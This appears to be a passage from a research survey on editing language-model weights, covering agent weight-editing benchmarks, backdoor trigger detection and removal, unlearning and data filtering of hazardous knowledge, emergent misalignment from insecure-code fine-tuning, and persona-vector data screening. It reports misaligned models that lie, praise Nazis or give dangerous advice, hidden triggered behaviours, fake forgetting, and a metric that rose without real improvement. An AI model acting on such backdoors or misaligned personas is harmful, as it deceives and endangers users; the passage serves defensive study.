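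The agent had to edit a model to improve four skills: following formatting instructions, writing SQL database queries, calling software tools, and playing tic-tac-toe. It was tested under several sets of rules. Under the main rules, it could use any method except gradients and had 50 forward passes. The hand-design rules required it to work out the edit by reasoning and allowed at most 10 passes for inspecting the model and checking the result. The one-step rules required it to calculate the edit from activations in a single step, with 25 passes. The search rules let it try edits and keep the best, again with 50 passes. A score of 0 means no improvement on the unedited model, and 100 is perfect.

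| Agent | Main rules | Hand design | One step | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.4 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.0 | 6.6 | 38.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 38.5 |

All four agents lost about half their score or more when they had to design the edit. When they could search, their scores were about the same as under the main rules, or higher. Moreira and Lumburovska conclude that the strongest agents succeed mainly by testing candidate edits.

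I wouldn't be the comparison's strictest defender, since the hand-design rules also cut the number of forward passes to a fifth.

Those rules give an agent less chance to inspect the model as well as to search, and a human expert would probably do worse under them too. Each of the four skills also had only one run. Still, Sol's 37.2 shows that design alone can achieve something, and the pattern matches Astra's logs, where the direction came quickly and the rest took hours of testing.

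Another comparison supports the same conclusion. OpenWSP poses 14 editing tasks twice, once with access to the weights only and once with forward passes allowed as well. Being able to run the model raised Sol's average score from 55.0 to 77.9 and Sonnet's from 25.4 to 74.7.

With these tools, agents can do much better on backdoors than Astra did by reading files. On ten tasks where the agent had to name the trigger phrase, Sol averaged 84.8. OpenWSP also has one backdoor-removal task, scored by multiplying the drop in how often the trigger works by the share of mathematical accuracy that the model keeps. The four strongest agents scored between 93 and 100, and none of the others scored above 6.4. Sonnet scored 100 despite averaging only 12.2 at naming triggers, so an agent may be able to remove a backdoor without being good at identifying one. But this is a single task with one attempt per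 agent, and a backdoor that researchers plant by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than a habit the model picked up in its original training.

OpenWSP is also some evidence against the idea that edits only uncover abilities the model already has. The three strongest agents scored at least 95 at teaching a small model a set of invented facts, which it can't have known. Sol raised a model's accuracy on SQL questions from 34% to 97% by changing roughly 900 of its weights (0.00026%). Other skills hardly improved. No agent scored above 33 on school-level mathematics, and none averaged more than 3.2 on completing program functions. Some of the successes also involved much larger edits. Sol changed every weight in a model to teach it to draw simple shapes.

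As a next step, Moreira and Lumburovska suggest letting a model edit its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies this, and also has the model repair a damaged copy of itself.

### Telling a blocked skill from a missing one

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set stricter limits on trial and error. Their software records every forward pass, blocks gradient descent, and sets aside any run that seems to break the rules. The score for a repair also counts its side effects:

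score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and D is the loss on a test of other abilities. The last two factors each lower the score by up to 10%, with the full 10% applied when the agent uses its whole allowance of changes (u) or computing (c). A perfect repair that loses 10 points on the test of other abilities and uses half of each allowance scores 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.72.

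Average scores on the 13 repair tasks ranged from 0.19 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.57 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.40. Sol's average covers only nine tasks, because Marasini and colleagues did not run it on the four about reasoning loops, which each take more than an hour of GPU time. The published averages imply that Opus scored about 0.46 on those nine tasks, which would make Sol's lead about 0.11 rather than 0.17.

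The loop tasks are the closest to Astra's repair of Qwen. Only two of the four agents that tried them scored above zero, Opus on three tasks and Sonnet on one. No agent's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. The scores are low partly because runs that the software set aside count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody has done that yet. For half of the benchmark's 42 tasks, the reference solution uses information that the agents did not have, so it's unclear how well anyone could do under the same limits.

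WeightBench also tests whether agents recognise when an edit can't work. Some of its requests concern a skill that the model has but can't use, like the mathematics that Qwen's loops kept it from using. Others need knowledge that the model never learned, so the right response is to leave the weights alone. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of these tasks, about what guessing gives, and the other two agents scored lower.

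An agent that can't tell which faults a targeted edit can fix may damage a model by attempting an impossible edit. But the line between fixable and unfixable faults is less firm than WeightBench assumes. WeightBench treats missing knowledge as impossible to add by a targeted edit, while the agents in OpenWSP did add invented facts, under looser limits on how much they could change.

### A better score without better answers

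A repair that passes its test may still have fixed the wrong thing. For example, one edit taught a small mathematics model to write braces in its answers to differential equations, to match the reference notation. In all three runs, Koltcov and colleagues' agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, worked out that the model was losing points for omitting the braces.

Of the three edits, one changed 64 columns in layers 15 and 19, another changed 85 columns in the last layer, and the third changed only two rows (3,072 weights) of the matrix that scores possible next tokens. On equations with polynomial right-hand sides, the third edit, the smallest, raised the notation score from 0.363 to 0.886, and 28 of 50 answers then matched the reference exactly. Random edits of the same size hardly changed the score, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the improvement.

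But the models didn't get better at solving equations. On 119 second-order equations that the agent had never seen, the unedited model solved 81% correctly and the edited ones between 76% and 83%. When Koltcov and colleagues multiplied the first edit by 1.5, the share of correct solutions on the practice set dropped from 88% to 40%. The notation score alone would not have revealed this drop, because it was still well above the original, at 0.542 compared with 0.461.

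The agent followed its instructions and was more effective than a prompt. Asking the model to use the reference notation did not change the score, and none of the model's 119 answers followed the instruction on how to write constants. The fault was in the choice of measure, which Koltcov and colleagues made deliberately.

The same procedure gave a real improvement when it used a better measure. The task was to sort online comments into seven emotions, and the unedited model was right on 8.4% of unseen comments, worse than guessing. The agent's three edits raised this to between 39% and 45%. In two of the runs, the agent trained a simple classifier on labelled comments to recognise emotions from the model's internal state, then wrote it into the rows that score the seven label words. Forcing the model to answer with one of the labels raised accuracy to only 16.7%, and writing random directions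 into the same rows raised it to only 16.9%, so most of the gain came from the classifier.

Koltcov and colleagues then used a standard statistical method, with no language model, to write a classifier into the same rows, and got 42.0%. As with Barry's linear program, an ordinary calculation could match the edit once the agent had found where to put it. Nobody has yet compared an agent with a conventional method that also has to find the location itself.

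In another task, the agent had to delete as many neurons as possible while preserving the model's ability to choose between the seven emotions, judged by which label it rated most likely. One run switched off the entire MLP in six layers and stayed within the permitted loss on both sets of unseen comments. But when the model wrote its own answers, it named one of the seven emotions only 2% of the time, down from 39%.

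## Removing hazardous knowledge: after training or before

An ability can seem to be gone on one test but not on another, as it did when the small Qwen model lost the MLPs in six of its layers. This is a serious problem when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something dangerous, because the model may fail a test and still have the knowledge.

Much of the knowledge that worries developers is dual-use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious person design a deadly pathogen. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and screen inputs and outputs, but a determined attacker may get past both. If the weights are public, anyone can change them, and the developer can't recall the copies.

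A developer can try to remove the knowledge itself by unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget it. The alternative is filtering, which removes the relevant documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. They need a forget set, which is text on the hazardous subject, and a retain set of other text. Training then minimises

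R + λF

R is small when the model still behaves as before on the retain set, F is small when the model performs badly on the forget set, and λ sets the balance between the two. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, F is the negative of the model's usual loss on the forget set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting those texts. The term R is essential. When researchers trained GPT-2 Small only to predict toxic text badly, with no such term, it lost the ability to write at all.

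Other methods change the vectors inside the model. One is called circuit breaking, though it has nothing to do with the twelve connections that researchers cut in GPT-2. It trains small add-ons until the model's vectors for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. If h is an original vector and h′ the new one, F can be the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative:

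F = max(0, h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖))

With h = (2, 0), a new vector (0, 2) reduces F to zero, and a later layer that reads the concept along the first axis then receives no signal. But F measures only the angle, just as gradient ascent measures only how badly the model predicts the text, so training can succeed by either measure while the knowledge remains in the weights.

### Scoring what a model has forgotten

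The most widely used test comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. An unlearning method looks successful if it lowers the WMDP score to about 25% without changing scores on general tests.

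A multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three language models shown the answer choices without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. The score can also understate what a model knows if unlearning has mainly damaged its ability to choose a letter.

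One can avoid the letters by showing the model only the question and calculating how probable it finds the text of each answer. The most probable answer counts as its choice. Since each additional token lowers the total probability, O'Brien and colleagues correct for length by averaging over an answer's n tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has five tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The short answer has a higher total probability (0.04, compared with about 0.01), but scoring by the average probability per token selects the long one.

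### Knowledge that stays in the weights

In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. There were 23 models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The training methods included gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR, K-FADE and CUT.

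Some of the models scored close to 25% when the answer choices were labelled with letters, as would be expected of a model with no knowledge of the subject. When the letters were left out, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

These models were probably not just guessing well. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a similar biology test to models that had read little about the subject, the models scored between 24% and 27%, so the test seems hard to pass without the knowledge. The other nine models are harder to interpret. They may have lost the knowledge, or unlearning may have disrupted them so much that they failed both tests.

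To see what unlearning had done, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They found two ways in which methods lowered scores without removing knowledge:

- In some models, cybersecurity text worked like the trigger of a backdoor. It set off a disturbance in the model's internal computation that kept the model from using what it knew. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were of this kind.
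- Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR blocked the answer close to the output. The model seemed to reach the right answer partway through its layers, and the last layers then suppressed it.

When the researchers reversed part of the change, some of the models gave correct answers again. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

The diagnosis depends on how much comparing neurons before and after training reveals, which the study also tested. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each, without knowing what they had learned. One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, a year that none of the audit prompts mentioned. 凤凰网 reports that the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of cases when it could only read the models' output. This rose to 61% when it could also push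 a model along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed it, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well. Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, but it had the training descriptions to check them against.

Other studies suggest that unlearned facts can return. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that accuracy on such facts could recover to 88% of its original level. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but not when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a maximum recovery rate of 84.3%, which is not typical.

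For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they intervened on the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model that has lost a dangerous fact might similarly give a plausible wrong answer rather than no answer.

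Some researchers think better unlearning is possible. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that the usual updates are not selective enough, because they also change representations that the model uses for many other subjects. Their method finds these common directions and removes them before calculating the update. For a single common direction, this is the same projection that editors use to remove toxicity from a weight matrix. They report that their method robustly unlearned WMDP facts from Llama 3.1 8B without disrupting its general performance. Shone and Dunlap's conclusion covers most of the methods they tested, so it does not rule out better unlearning.

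### Training a model without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered documents related to biological weapons out of the training data. They wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the subject would be harder to misuse, even for someone who could change its weights.

Running a classifier on all of the roughly 410 million web documents in their collection would take a lot of compute, so they began with a list of suspicious terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialised terms from 15,231 relevant scientific papers, then checked whether each term was related to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, including about 92% of the web documents.

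ModernBERT, a small text classifier, could then classify the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. They also set the threshold for removing a document very low, because they preferred losing harmless documents to letting hazardous ones through.

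They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, had a higher share of scientific and instructional text. The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it added the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents. For another model, they filtered the data with both the list and the classifier throughout.

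| Filter | Biology questions with letters | Biology questions without letters | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

For the column with letters, the researchers had removed 405 questions that all three of the answers-only models got right.

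Without lettered answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With them, the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed only two fifths to half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

General ability hardly declined. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading test, LAMBADA, so filtering probably didn't make the models better overall. A more important limitation is that the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard biology questions, so there was not much knowledge for the filter to keep out.

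At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that this reduced the models' margin above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities. Accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing gives 25%, the margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose held up.

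It is hard to know how much filtering commercial developers do. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of training.

### How long the ignorance lasts

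Filtering's advantage is clearest when someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The models learned some of it, but O'Brien writes that they still ended well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so the researchers put the improvement at more than a factor of ten.

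Even training on harmless text can undo unlearning. When the researchers trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the hazardous subject than before. This is consistent with the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

Filtering doesn't keep hazardous knowledge out of a model permanently, though. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what each model had already been trained on. Anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably train it for a few thousand more. The researchers think the harder part may be getting good text to train on, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

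Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt, so a search tool could supply the information missing from their training data. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer.

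Circuit breaking was also slightly better on the questions with lettered answers, and models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks. No model withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false information about the subject, expecting false beliefs to last even longer than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and on several tests the models scored higher than with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers more easily.

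### What filtering costs

Running the filter takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. Its larger drawback is that it wrongly removes some documents. In a test collection, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The error rate is probably higher on real web text, because hazardous documents made up more than a third of the test collection. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents. If 1% of all the documents had been hazardous, at least 88% of those it removed would have been harmless. The benchmarks show little damage, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that these tests may not detect other effects of losing so much text.

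Filters also let some hazardous documents through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem could get worse as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. It may also be unclear which documents are hazardous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine harmless-looking pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces could affect many beneficial uses.

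Filtering also requires a new training run whenever a developer discovers that the filter missed a topic, or wants one version for the public and another for a vetted laboratory. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 GPUs, and a frontier model takes far more. With four topics that can each be included or left out, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, each of which needs its own training run.

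Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. Further training could make this model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as an unfiltered one, and prompts containing examples of bad replies worked even better on it than on the unfiltered model. The researchers hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge.

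### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

A method called gradient routing avoids some of these costs by letting the model read the hazardous documents but controlling which weights learn from them. As *Gradient Routing* (2024) explains, it applies a mask to the gradients that depends on the training example. For masks on individual weights, a training step becomes

θ′ = θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

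θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on example x. The mask m(x) has one entry per weight, usually 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a network has three weights, and the developer reserves the third for virology. On a virology text, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.5) and the mask is (0, 0, 1). With η = 0.1, the weights change by (0, 0, −0.05), so only the third one learns from the text.

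Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking. They reserve some of the attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- On text that clearly belongs to the subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- On text that clearly does not belong to it, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
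- On uncertain text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This edit is simple and requires no search for the right weights, because the developer chose them in advance and trained the rest of the network to work without them. In ordinary models, by contrast, causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, and unlearning often left the knowledge in place.

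The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues found that a biology article mislabelled as uncertain mostly changes the reserved weights, even though it could change any weight. This is probably because the reserved weights already handle similar text. If a filter missed the same article, the whole model would learn from it.

They first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. When some of the Spanish stories were unlabeled, deleting the reserved weights removed more Spanish than filtering did, though it also made the model somewhat worse at English. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models than in smaller ones.

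A second test removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. At any level of performance on other subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

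Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each model needed to become as good at predicting biology as a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering related subjects as well | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

So the deletion lasted about as long as if the model had never been trained on the articles, and about seven times as long as unlearning did. But these are small models, and biology as a whole is much broader and easier to label than knowledge about weapons.

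*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each subject. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised dual-use code. The developer can delete any combination of the four modules, so one training run produces all 16 possible versions of the model.

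Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The difference between keeping a module and deleting it grew with model size. Deletion also held up about as well as filtering when the researchers retrained the models on a small amount of the removed material.

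All of these results measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a harmful task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Like filtering, GRAM requires the developer to name the subject before training begins, and it can't fix a model that already exists. It may also fail where a dangerous capability depends on the same general knowledge as many useful ones, because deleting a module leaves that general knowledge in place.

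## Correcting conduct by changing the training data

Filtering documents before training kept hazardous facts out of a model, but did little to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Developers shape such conduct mostly by fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can change a model's general behaviour, sometimes for the worse. One such harmful change, discovered in 2025, allows a fairly direct comparison between intervening inside a model and giving it better examples.

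### Insecure code and bad character

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code. But in an effect called emergent misalignment, they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

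Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. So did models fine-tuned on the insecure answers paired with user requests for them, for instance to teach a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset is harmless because nobody needs to assume bad intentions to explain the answers. The effect also depends on the model, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

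How often such a model misbehaves depends heavily on how it is prompted. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate at 90% insecure code was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the same instruction raised the rate from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

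Further diluting the bad data helped less than the results on plain questions suggest. With only 20% insecure code, the rates in the Python format were still 22.3% and 31.2%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

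### A toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal cause. They first showed that the problem extends well beyond code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, although it gives the model only a score and no bad answers to copy. Some of the reasoning models trained this way wrote about having a "bad boy" persona.

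The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and searched for those responsible in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's residual stream, to see whether it caused misalignment.
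3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the misaligned models, to see whether this suppressed it.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other leading features were related to sarcasm.

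A proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code, so the model can fit the new examples by imitating that character more strongly. This also makes the model more likely to do the other things that character would do.

The steering results alone would be weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on misalignment. The stronger evidence is that the toxic persona feature perfectly separated aligned models from misaligned ones in every subject tested. But the explanation is probably too simple, since different datasets produced different kinds of misbehaviour and no single feature reproduced any of them exactly.

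### Thirty-five steps of good examples

Wang and colleagues corrected a misaligned model with very little further training. They took a GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 answers containing insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

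Both remedies stop the misbehaviour on the standard prompts, but neither experiment shows what happens when a prompt resembles the original bad data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for the data remedy, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The repaired GPT-4o was almost never misaligned on the plain questions, but in the Python format it was misaligned in 0.41% of answers, about ten times as often. That rate is small compared with those in the mixed-data experiment, but a developer who tested only the plain questions would have missed the problem.

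Fine-tuning seems to have milder side effects than steering. The model repaired with 10,000 examples did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, whereas models with untreated emergent misalignment scored only 47.4%. When Wang and colleagues steered with a feature, they chose the strongest push that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This limit suited an experiment about causes, but would hardly be acceptable in a commercial product.

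It is less clear which repair would last longer. Steering works only while someone applies it, although a fixed steering vector could be stored in the weights as a constant added to a layer's output. Fine-tuning changes the weights by default, but it may not undo the original training. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good examples may mainly suppress the spread of the misbehaviour beyond code. A small number of bad examples might also reverse the correction, if about 140 good ones are enough to produce it.

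Training on good examples looks like the better repair for this fault, because it takes few resources and doesn't require knowing where in the network the fault is. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to train away.

### Choosing examples by looking inside

Interpretability can also help a developer choose training data, while training still makes the actual change. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment showed up on their test prompts only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with 5% insecure code misbehaves when it has to answer in Python strings. The feature may therefore have reflected a real change that the standard questions did not reveal.

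This kind of check still requires training a model first. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, can assess examples before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how to make one. A language model writes system prompts that encourage a trait, such as sycophancy, and others that discourage it. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector v is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers, like the direction that Astra found for Qwen's loops.

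To screen a training example, one compares its answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. If a_train and a_own are the average activations on the two answers, and v is scaled to length 1, the example's score is

(a_train − a_own)·v

If v = (0.6, 0.8), a_train = (2, 1) and a_own = (1, 0.5), the projections onto v are 2.0 and 1.0. The score is the difference, 1.0, so training on this answer would probably push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because some questions tend to produce flattery from any model.

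Generating all those answers takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activation at the last token of the prompt as a stand-in for the model's own answer. It screens ordinary instruction data, which can weaken a model's safety even though it looks harmless, and scores each example using a direction for compliance with requests. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply increased the success of harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left the models' safety intact.

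Differences between datasets can be subtle. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of writing training text that teaches a model a false fact, and repeated the comparison for seven facts. Each vector perfectly separated new examples with its trait from those without it, but sycophancy was the only trait that distinguished the two kinds of text for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The method's main limitation, according to the study, is that it can detect only traits somebody has chosen in advance.

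Developers can also use the same vector to prevent a trait instead of screening for it. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the examples while learning less of it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this with data that raised the share of answers showing a trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partially suppressed the trait.

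Steering the original models away from a trait as they generated text reduced the trait to below 6%, usually with coherence above 89%. This was an easier task because these models had not learned the trait from the data. Even so, suppressing hallucination in a Llama model cut its coherence to 40%. The vectors also affected how readily models refused harmful requests, mostly for the better. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

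### Sixteen examples, used in two ways

The comparison between good examples and steering is not quite fair to either, because the two methods started from different information. Skianis and Likas gave editing and fine-tuning the same sixteen examples in an experiment where language models wrote simple tasks into the weights of a 494-million-parameter model. The last column shows the results when a question-and-answer prompt replaced the task's original format.

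| Method | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy | Accuracy with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5% | 13% |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.4 million | 90.4% | 31% |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0% | 16% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6% | 13% |
| Trained rank-one update | 4.4 million | 88.2% | 48% |
| LoRA | 22 million | 87.9% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 494 million | 86.5% | 56% |

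The trained rank-one update is smaller than its row in the table suggests. It changes every entry of one matrix, but about 5,800 numbers determine all of those changes, a count comparable to that of a typical edit.

In the original format, none of the differences between editors and training methods remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The accuracies also include only finished runs. Opus did not finish 4 of its 18 runs, and its average falls to 80.5% if those runs are scored as it left them.

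In about half of the runs examined, the editor also used extra examples of its own. When Skianis and Likas added those examples to the training data, the fine-tuning methods scored between 88.2% and 90.7%. They also tested the editors with only the original sixteen examples. Over three data splits, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for training.

The new wording hurt the edits more because many of them begin with a detector for the prompt's format. Among the detectors that could be checked, a typical one had an activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on other tasks in the same format, and 0.00 on ordinary text. This kept the edit from affecting ordinary text, but also left it inactive when someone asked the same question differently.

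When Astra was told that four wordings would count, its accuracy on the question-and-answer wording rose to 85%. But on five wordings it was not told about, its edits averaged 20.9%, within the fine-tuned models' range of 17.1–29.8%. The unedited model scored 79.9% on those five wordings when its prompt included the sixteen examples. With so few examples, both editing and fine-tuning mostly teach the task in the wordings they cover.

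Adding data is a simple way to improve the training methods. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 90.5% with 32 examples, but nobody tested the editors with more than 16.

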